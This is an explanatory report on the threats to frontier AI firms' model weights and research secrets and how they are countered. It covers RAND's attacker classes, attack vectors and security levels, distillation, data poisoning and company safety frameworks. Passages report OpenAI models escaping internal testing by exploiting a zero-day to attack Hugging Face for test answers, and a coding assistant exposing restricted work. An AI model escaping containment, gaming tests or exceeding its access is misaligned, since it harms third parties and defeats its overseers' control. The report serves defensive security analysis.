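# How AI firms identify and mitigate cybersecurity threats to their own frontier models

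## What a frontier AI firm has to protect

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The few firms that build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have to keep other people from stealing, altering or copying them. They mostly use ordinary computer security methods, such as passwords, locked rooms, network monitoring and staff checks. But a model is an unusual thing to protect, because a large share of a firm's spending goes into producing a single set of files, and anyone who obtains those files can use them almost immediately.

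### Weights

The files hold the model's weights. A modern AI model is a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, which engineers call a weight or parameter. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) explains that developers train the network by feeding it enormous numbers of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to correct the network's mistakes. The model's abilities exist only in these weights, not in instructions that someone wrote.

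Firms that keep their weights private rarely publish how many there are, so the best illustration of their size is a model that anyone can download. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Moonshot stores each one in about four bits, or half a byte, so the full set takes up about 1.4 terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive.

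The investment behind such a drive can be very large. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies spend far more than this overall. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025, and more than that in the first half of 2026 alone. Those sums presumably cover serving customers as well as research, so they are not the cost of any one model.

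RAND puts weights first because they are the product of all the computing, training data and algorithmic refinements that went into the model. A competitor needs all three to reproduce the weights, but someone who steals them needs only the model's architecture, meaning the plan of how its layers fit together, and enough hardware to run the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

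The hardware a thief would need to run a stolen model is cheap by comparison. Raymond (2026) estimated in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要?* that running Kimi K3 at a practical speed takes about 12 to 16 Nvidia H200 chips and costs 100 to 200 million yen, or around a million US dollars. Few individuals could pay that, but a government or a large company easily could. A thief would not need the far larger amount of hardware required to serve millions of paying customers.

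### Why nobody can undo a theft

Thieves steal model weights by copying them, which leaves the original unchanged. SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that a skilled intruder could therefore steal the weights without the owner ever finding out.

A firm that discovers its weights have been stolen has few remedies. It can replace stolen passwords and keys and repair the flaw that let the intruder in, but it cannot disable the stolen weights, because they run on any suitable computer without contacting the firm's servers and can be copied without loss. A court might order a rival company to delete its copy, but checking that it had complied would be very hard, and a foreign intelligence service would not answer to the court.

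By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked and could not be taken back. It cited press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French firm Mistral in 2024.

After a theft, the value of continuing to protect a model depends on where the copy went. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is publicly available. If a single government holds the weights in secret, the firm still has good reason to keep them from other thieves. The loss also shrinks as newer models overtake the stolen one.

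### The other assets

A thief may want the know-how that produced a model's weights more than the weights themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems materially better or cheaper. Examples include network designs, ways of cleaning data at scale, recipes for refining a model after its first training, and tricks for running it faster. The paper reports that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, the same hardware could achieve about 2.8 times as much each year. A rival who acquires several years of these improvements at once can make up for having fewer chips.

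Research insights are harder to guard than a file because they are scattered across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. Some of the most valuable are also short. Experts at a RAND workshop thought an idea like the attention mechanism in the transformer, the network design behind most current models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

Stolen weights immediately give a thief the capability of one model, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that the two assets overlap, since access to weights can reveal some of the innovations that produced them.

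Firms scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. RAND gives this as a reason for concentrating on weights, since the firm never had exclusive control of the data. But firms also pay people to label examples and use other models to generate them, and a competitor cannot simply download that material.

Unreleased models need protection at least as much as released ones. A firm may use a model internally for some time before customers see it, and a thief who steals it during that period gets the firm's lead over competitors as well as the model's weights. Firms also have to protect the records that any large company keeps. In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned that hackers or insiders could reach information about its models, its other intellectual property, its finances and its users' personal data, according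 to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Credentials (passwords, access tokens and cryptographic keys) matter mainly because they give access to everything else. Most of the firm's systems cannot distinguish an attacker who holds an engineer's credentials from the engineer.

Besides keeping its models secret, a firm must protect their integrity, which means making sure that nobody alters the weights, or the code and data that produce them, without permission. An attacker can alter a model without touching the weights file by slipping misleading examples into the training data so that the finished model behaves badly, a technique called data poisoning. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) name data poisoning and the theft of industry secrets as threats to advanced systems. They asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to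 rank the field's needs by importance, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first.

### One model from training to release

Different people and programs can access a model's weights at different stages of its development and use. RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research, internal use, the service offered to the public, and copies that run on another organisation's premises.

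**Training.** Bengio and colleagues report that pre-training, which gives the model its broad base of knowledge, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The chips hold the weights in memory, and the training software saves full copies at intervals so that a crash does not waste the run. The engineers who manage the run can access the weights, and the machines' administrators, who may work for another company, potentially can too. Anthropic, for example, relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Any program that runs on those machines with enough permissions, including a component that an outside programmer wrote years ago, can also in principle read or change the weights.

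Researchers then refine the raw model in a stage called post-training. Copies tend to multiply at this stage because different teams want versions to experiment on. The people who grade the model's answers need to see only text. RAND says many of the other controls depend on first confining all copies to a few monitored systems.

The firm uses the model internally for its own code and research, often before release. The users may number in the thousands (Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026), and they include AI agents, which are models that can use tools to carry out tasks on their own. Some of these agents work inside the network the firm is trying to protect.

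People can use a model without being able to read its weights, and much of RAND's advice relies on this. An employee can send a question to a program that holds the weights and receive an answer, even if the program has no command for copying them. Architecture is harder to protect this way because researchers and engineers have to know its details to improve the model.

**Evaluation.** Before release, the firm tests the model for dangerous abilities, sometimes with outside help. Testers need to query the model and occasionally retrain it, but they seldom need the model file. At this stage the firm must also start guarding against the model itself, because some tests give it hacking tools and a target. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI models broke out during internal testing in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

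**Public serving.** Customers reach the finished model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. Millions of strangers can send inputs and read outputs, but they cannot read the weights unless a flaw in the serving software lets a crafted request run code on the firm's machines. Serving also increases the firm's exposure because every group of machines that answers requests must hold the weights in memory, and the service has to stay online. Some interfaces also return the probability that the model gave to each word, or let customers train a private version further. Each such feature gives outsiders slightly more information or control.

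If the firm lets another organisation run the model on its own premises, the weights are only as safe as that organisation's buildings, networks and staff.

### Theft, tampering, copying and misuse

News reports tend to group several different events together as AI security. These events call for different defences, and a firm can be strong against one and weak against another.

Weight theft, or exfiltration, means moving the weight files out of the firm's systems without permission. The attacker has to break in or already have access, and then get a very large file out. RAND considers the size an advantage for the defender, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice and block than a page of notes.

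Tampering also requires access to the firm's systems or suppliers, but the attacker must be able to change something and may not take anything out. A monitor that watches for large outgoing transfers would then miss it. Unlike theft, tampering can sometimes be undone, if the firm notices the change and has kept a clean copy from before it.

Someone can copy a model through its interface, without breaking in, by posing as a customer, collecting the model's answers in bulk and training another model on them, a technique known as distillation. This produces an imitation with its own weights. The evidence is in customer traffic, which a team guarding the weights files might never check.

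Misuse occurs when a user gets the model to help with something the firm forbids, without stealing or altering it. NDTV Profit reports that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating its programming tool, Claude Code, in attempts to break into roughly 30 targets around the world. The hackers never held the weights, and Anthropic could see what they were doing because the model ran on its service.

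### Models that anyone can download

Developers that publish their models' weights need to protect them from theft only until release. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July, so it still had to keep them secret for the eleven days in between. It has other secrets to protect even now, because, as Digital Trends notes, it has not released its complete training data or every part of the training process.

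Integrity remains a concern for as long as people use the model. Someone who downloads a 1.5-terabyte file needs to know that it is the one the developer published, because altered copies are common. Raymond reports that volunteers were posting compressed versions of Kimi K3 soon after it came out, with the weights rounded to take less memory. Most such versions are useful and harmless, but anyone who runs one is trusting the person who made it as well as Moonshot.

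### Why stolen weights matter to the public

Theft can cost a firm money, but it also removes some of the model's safeguards, so how much to spend on preventing it is not a question for shareholders alone. Safeguards come in two layers. The developer runs one layer around the model, which includes filters that block dangerous requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns, and the power to close accounts. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which relays a Financial Times investigation, points out that a thief who runs the weights on private machines avoids all of these.

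Training builds the other layer of safeguards into the weights, for instance by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. Anyone who obtains the file gets that layer too, but can change the weights to get around it. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said the safeguards on downloadable models can be bypassed and are "effectively meaningless". The same applies to a stolen model, because the thief also has the complete weights.

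How much danger a theft adds depends on which models anyone can already download. Moonshot says its downloadable model, Kimi K3, trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed models at certain tasks. Someone who stole a leading model would gain whatever abilities it has that Kimi K3 lacks, but stealing an older model might give them little they couldn't download.

More than 70 companies signed a July 2026 letter arguing that open-weight models improve security. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's models, it turned to open-weight models after the safeguards on leading closed models had blocked its work. But the argument depends on everyone having the model, so it does not apply to a secret theft, after which only the thief has the model without safeguards and the people who must defend against the thief lack the same access.

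## Identifying attackers and their routes to a model

A firm cannot guard every asset against everyone, so its security team has to decide which attacks to prepare for. Security engineers call the result a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, how they could get it and how likely they are to succeed.

The team starts by listing assets, such as weights, research insights and credentials. For each asset, it lists who might want it and their motives and means. A rival company might want the weights of an unreleased model to save years of research. A criminal group might demand a ransom for them, and an intelligence service might want the model for its own hacking. An employee might copy the weights because they hold a grudge or because someone is threatening them.

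Next the team lists the routes to each asset and rates every pairing of attacker and route, because a route that is hopeless for one attacker can be easy for another. An intelligence service, for example, has realistic ways to bribe a senior engineer, but a hobbyist does not. The team then decides which pairings are in scope, which means the firm will pay for defences that should stop them. It accepts the remaining risks, usually because the defences would cost too much or slow research down. The team has to repeat the exercise after any important change, such as when the firm trains a more capable model, takes on a new supplier or suffers a break-in.

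Firms have good reason to keep their threat models private, since a list of likely attacks would reveal their weak points. RAND accepts this but argues that outsiders need a common scale, because one security team's unusual view of the threat could affect people far beyond the firm. Its 2024 report on model weights offers one.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation.

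| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; better hackers making untargeted attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No hacking infrastructure, no access to the firm |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
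| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; insiders have access but fewer resources |
| OC4 | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, state powers of interception |
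| OC5 | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, some with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each class includes the abilities of all the classes below it. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so one intelligence agency can run operations in two classes. RAND thinks the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. It cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on all its cyber operations, which is less than the maximum budget for one OC5 operation.

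RAND's OC3 category covers two kinds of attacker. A criminal group has money and skill but starts outside the firm, while a disgruntled researcher may have neither but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND grouped them because stopping either takes a similar level of investment, though the defences only partly overlap. A firm that says it can stop OC3 attackers might therefore be able to stop only one of the two kinds.

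The classes measure attackers' means but not their motives, so the firm has to assess motives itself. For example, a state with OC5 resources poses little threat to a model it has no interest in.

### The 38 routes

RAND lists nine categories of attack vectors, 38 in all, that an attacker could use to get closer to a model's weights. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented on it considered it likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. Several vectors involve a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker and the wider security community have not yet found or fixed.

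The table below gives the highest score of any vector in each category, for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means an attempt has at most a 20% chance of success, and a score of 5 means it has more than an 80% chance.

| Category | Vectors | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Flaws with an available patch; known flaws without a full patch; individual zero-days; a large supply of zero-days | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
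| Compromising credentials | Tricking staff; cracking passwords; using exposed credentials; widening access already gained | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; flaws in the control software; secrets that a protocol depends on | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | Wrong settings; less secure extra copies; less secure ways to log in | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
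| AI-specific | Existing flaws in machine learning software; sabotage of its suppliers; prompts that trigger code; extracting a model through its interface; distillation | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Hard-to-reach data or networks | Reaching computers cut off from networks; side channels; wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access | Direct access to sensitive machines; planted devices; access to devices elsewhere; evading entry controls; breaking hardware protections; armed break-in; military takeover | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
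| Supply chain | Outside services and equipment; outside code; vendors who hold information | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; placing a job candidate; leverage over the organisation; access that the organisation approves | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Amateurs score above 1 on ten of the 38 vectors, most of which rely on a mistake by the firm, such as leaving a password exposed or a known flaw unpatched. OC5 attackers score 5 on twenty. OC1 to OC3 attackers score 1 and states score higher on nine vectors (the count is eight in RAND's text but nine in its table), including planting a job candidate, bypassing a building's entry controls, and armed break-in.

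Attacks usually combine several vectors. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private online chat had gained access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, on the day the firm announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also guessed where to find the model, using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. A threat model that covered contractors and leaked information only separately could easily have missed this combination.

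RAND's list covers only the theft of weights, so a firm worried about tampering, such as data poisoning, or about theft of its research needs separate lists for those. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 vectors for stealing algorithmic insights, six of them new. These six include watching a researcher's screen, drawing information out of staff in conversation, and the risk from former employees. Such methods matter much more when the secret is short enough to remember. The researchers also list the firm's own AI tools as a route, because a coding assistant with broad access may reveal restricted work to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

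### How RAND rated them

Each score estimates the chance that one operation by the most capable attacker in its class would succeed against one target. RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with only widely available defences. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. The score also accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to attack, given the cost and risk.

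These definitions make the scores easy to misread. A score of 1 covers chances of success of up to 20%, so theft can still be likely if many groups try. If 20 groups each made one independent attempt with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A high score does not mean that theft is likely, because an attack may require several steps. An attacker who needs three separate steps, each with a 70% chance of success, completes all three only about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), though the odds improve if the firm fails to notice the first attempt and the attacker can try again.

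The ratings come from expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 who worked at frontier AI companies, four who previously had, six government national security staff, six security industry experts and two insider threat specialists. RAND asked for their estimates, had them correct draft scores, and then held workshops where they could debate. Most commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. The final scores are RAND's judgment of where opinion centred, not averages, and RAND overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when there were known cases of it.

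The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and about OC1 to OC3. They disagreed much more about spying, physical access, supply chains and what states can do, so the scores are least certain for the attackers who could do the most damage. They did come to agree that insiders are a significant risk.

RAND warns that its scores may be too low. States probably have methods unknown to outsiders, and they reuse their tools, so attacking one more target costs them less than developing an attack from scratch. Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes a foreign government working in secret, and a firm whose own government wanted its weights would be in a much worse position. But a leading AI firm should have better defences than RAND's average company, which would make the scores too high for it. Outsiders can't easily tell which error is larger.

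### Using the ratings to choose a defence

Suppose a firm is considering three defences. One would protect staff against social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access. Another would make it harder for a bribed employee to take the weights. The third would shield buildings against side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secret data from signals that a computer gives off, such as electromagnetic emissions. RAND gives these ratings:

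| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The firm should deal with social engineering first, because every class of attacker has a reasonable chance of succeeding with it. One defence is to require staff to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so that a password alone isn't enough. This also hinders states, which have no reason to use an expensive method when a deceptive email would work. Shielding the building would therefore gain the firm very little if its logins remained weak.

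Protection against bribery comes next. RAND generally requires a defence starting at the lowest attacker class that scores above 1, which for bribery is OC3. The firm needs this protection if it wants to stop criminal groups or industrial spies. Barring anyone from copying the weights alone would also help against dishonest employees.

Shielding matters only if the firm intends to resist states, and even OC5 attackers score just 3. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise firms that may eventually need the strongest protection to start planning now for measures that take a long time, including physical infrastructure. A shielded facility may take years to build, whereas a firm can hand out security keys within weeks.

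### Which attackers firms plan to stop

Firms' public commitments give some idea of which attackers they aim to stop. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers had committed to security that would stop criminal groups and insiders, roughly RAND's OC3 category, while others had made no such commitment. That commitment does not cover an intelligence service that has made the firm a priority. This limit may be realistic, since Bengio and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

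To decide who belongs on the list, a firm needs information about attackers that it may never get from its own systems. Governments have some of the best information and occasionally publish it. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes an advisory that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI jointly issued in September 2026. The three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of large-scale distillation from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge.

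An advisory like this gives a security team the attackers' names, motive and methods, which include using resellers that hide a customer's country and spreading requests across pools of paid accounts. It is also a reason to revisit RAND's 2024 ratings, which gave distillation a score of 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3 and OC4, and 3 for OC5. Those scores seem too low if the agencies are right that six companies have been distilling models successfully for well over a year. The comparison is not exact, because a distilled model may match the original at only some tasks.

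The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded group, have also agreed to share information with each other on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Meserole (2026), who directs the Forum, described the agreement to a US House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape*. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many developers also have voluntary channels to the US government. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law, which suggests that legal worries still prevent some sharing.

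Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. A firm might therefore not know that a foreign service is targeting it unless an official tells it.

Red teams, which are people or systems used to test a defence by attacking it, can show that a route works but not whether anyone plans to use it. Past incidents can show both, but only for attacks that someone noticed.

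### How AI changes what attackers can do

RAND published its ratings before AI models could find software flaws in large numbers. It marked social engineering, password cracking and the five AI-specific vectors as likely to change very rapidly, but not the search for individual zero-days, which has changed very visibly since then. In 2024, RAND scored that vector 1 for OC1, 2 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, because finding a new flaw usually took an experienced specialist.

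Meserole describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used the leading models of spring 2025 to find 15 zero-days in open-source software. Google's Big Sleep system had found about 20 by that summer. The OpenAI models that broke out of testing in July 2026 found and exploited a zero-day by themselves to break out, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*.

RAND defines its classes by resources, so an amateur with $1,000 stays in OC1 even though AI lets them do more with the money. If a model can do part of the work of ten professionals, someone with an OC1 or OC2 budget can attempt attacks that RAND thought only OC3 groups could manage, and a firm should raise its ratings for the lower classes to match. Meserole reports that relatively unskilled criminals are already making money this way, including by selling ransomware that AI wrote. Groups linked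 to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI agents at every stage of their operations, so the stronger attackers are improving too.

It is hard to say how far the ratings should move. The OpenAI test involved an unreleased model, and the company had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. An amateur cannot get that combination. AI also helps much more with some routes than with others. It can replace much of the skilled labour in finding flaws or writing convincing messages, but it cannot provide a state's legal cover, its wiretaps or an agent who has spent ten years inside a supplier. AI has probably narrowed the gap between amateurs and criminal groups more than the gap between criminal groups and states.

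The usual reply is that defenders have the same tools. Meserole argues that they should use AI to find and patch flaws before attackers do, sort through security alerts and write safer code. For example, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company investigated its break-in with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. It ran the model on its own machines, so the credentials that the attackers had touched never left its systems.

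Frontier firms are better placed to benefit than most defenders because they have the strongest models before anyone else and can search their own source code, which an outside attacker usually cannot see. But they still have to fix the flaws they find, and they depend on suppliers and volunteer programmers who may lack both the models and the time. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) cautions that defenders will need time to find and build the right tools. The reply is therefore fairly convincing for software a firm writes itself and less convincing for software it gets from others, and it does little to address the risk of a bribed employee.

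### The public record on stolen weights

Bengio and colleagues report no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. This does not contradict RAND's earlier list of one or two leading models that had leaked, because Bengio and colleagues counted only thefts. Intruders had broken into AI companies by then, including Microsoft, where they reached email systems.

None of the best-known incidents of 2026 was a confirmed theft of model weights either. The group that reached Claude Mythos used the model, but Fortune does not report that it took the weights. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get test answers. The distillation that US agencies described used public interfaces. In autumn 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both firms,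 according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. NDTV gives no evidence for the claim, and even a spy there might not have reached the weights.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that weights are safe, since an owner may never notice the copying. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups such as state hackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

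A firm that discovers a break-in may not disclose it publicly. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* describes how an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed their technology. The company told its staff and board, but the public found out only when the press reported the breach the following year.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a leading model's weights. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has done so, and an 80% chance that such a theft would still be secret. Hearing of no confirmed case should lower their estimate only to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%. Both starting figures are invented, but similar figures give a similarly small change.

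The lack of a known theft of a leading model is some reason to think that amateurs and criminals have not yet succeeded. A criminal group would probably try to sell the model or demand a ransom, and a hobbyist might well boast about the theft or post the files online, so their thefts would be much harder to keep secret for years. The lack of a known case is weaker evidence about intelligence services, which would gain most by running a stolen model privately and telling nobody.

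## Deciding how much security a model needs

After listing attackers and attack routes, a firm has to decide which attackers its defences must stop for a particular model, and by when. This depends mainly on what the model can do. An intelligence service has little reason to steal a model that only writes advertising copy, so the firm can concentrate on ordinary criminals. But a state might badly want a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon or do the work of a whole research department, and one theft could harm people who have never dealt with the firm.

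Too little security is dangerous because nobody can undo a theft. But strict security slows researchers down, and a firm that falls behind its competitors may lose the revenue that pays for its defences.

The date matters because the defences have to be ready by the time training starts. Some take years to build, so the firm has to guess what its models will be able to do several years from now.

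### The five security levels

RAND grades defences on a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which match its five classes of attacker. A system at SL3, for instance, should stop OC3 attackers. Each level includes every measure from the levels below it and adds more, such as these:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multi-factor login; access controls and logs for sensitive files; fairly frequent software updates |
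| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices; hardware security keys for sensitive access; mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder; an insider threat programme; two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory; four independent layers |
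| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states (OC5) | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; hardware and software made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers; eight independent layers |

The number of layers rises because strong attackers can probably get past any single defence. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of beating any one layer. If the layers are independent, the chance of beating all of them is 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. Real layers are rarely fully independent, since one stolen administrator account may open several at once.

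A firm gets much of SL1 by using modern software and a large cloud provider. SL2 mostly means applying basic security measures everywhere, but it leaves out insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, the firm has to assume that an attacker already has some unexpected access. At SL4, it stops trusting software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and may have to change how it sets up its data centres. At SL5, it puts secrecy ahead of keeping the service running. For example, if a critical fault stopped production, engineers could not plug an outside device into the isolated network to find the cause.

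Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A firm with excellent network defences can still lose its model's weights through one forgotten, poorly protected copy. RAND describes its lists as estimated minimum requirements for each level, not a formal standard, and accepts that a firm might get the same protection in a slightly different way.

The upper levels are also much less certain than the lower ones. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and argued over details at SL3. Above that they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether to cut the number of people with authorised access to the weights to the low tens, which some considered essential and others unnecessary or unworkable. RAND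 cautiously defines SL5 as a system that one could plausibly claim would stop most top-priority operations, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve it.

General security guides, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mostly leave each organisation to set its own requirements. RAND chose fixed levels for AI because two firms could otherwise both promise "robust" security and mean very different things.

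### How safety frameworks set the level

Most leading firms now decide how much security a model needs by using a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The framework describes capability thresholds, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. The firm tests its models against these thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs stronger protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025, and eleven of the policies covered the security of model weights.

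Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, includes three thresholds that directly concern model theft. For each, Anthropic separates its own plan from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

The lowest of the three covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, and recommends that the whole industry take precautions against opportunistic theft. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, which is Anthropic's own scale, and ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3.)

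A higher threshold covers models that could replace the few specialists able to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry secure these models to roughly SL4, but in its own plan it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses.

Anthropic also recommends roughly SL4 once AI can automate AI research. It would consider this threshold reached if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic's own plan for this stage includes ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had begun this research. The company also plans to log all critical development work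 and have AI search the logs for threats.

Anthropic began separating its own plans from its recommendations in version 3.0, in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Anthropic says it dropped this approach because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one firm paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the firms with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

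This argument has some force for theft in particular. A thief needs only one frontier model and will probably target the firm with the weakest security. Excellent security at Anthropic would therefore add little if a competitor with an equally good model had poor security. But every firm could use the same argument to justify not improving its own security.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay until it could make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong case of that kind. It would then delay until its safeguards matched theirs.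 Neither promise would apply if Anthropic were in a close race with even one careless competitor, although the temptation to cut corners would be greatest then. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, gave the change a mixed review in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep, but worried that other firms would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

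Anthropic had already narrowed the threats its defences must stop. In October 2024 it removed distillation from the threats covered by its lower ASL-2 standard, because it judged that models at that level were not yet dangerous enough to require that protection. In May 2025 it decided that the ASL-3 standard need not protect against any sophisticated insider, or any insider under a state's influence. Before that, the only insiders it had excluded were those both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state.

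Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. A jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, seemed more likely to cause that than theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model. This reasoning works fairly well for an insider who passes the weights to a government, which would probably keep them secret. It is less convincing for an insider who posts them online, because that would give many people the model at once. For models that can automate research, Anthropic takes a much stricter view and says that controls across the industry should cover every employee and contractor, including the chief executive.

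**OpenAI.** The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two main thresholds. A "High" model, such as one that helps novices create known biological threats, needs security controls while OpenAI is developing it and effective safeguards before release. A "Critical" model, such as one that helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

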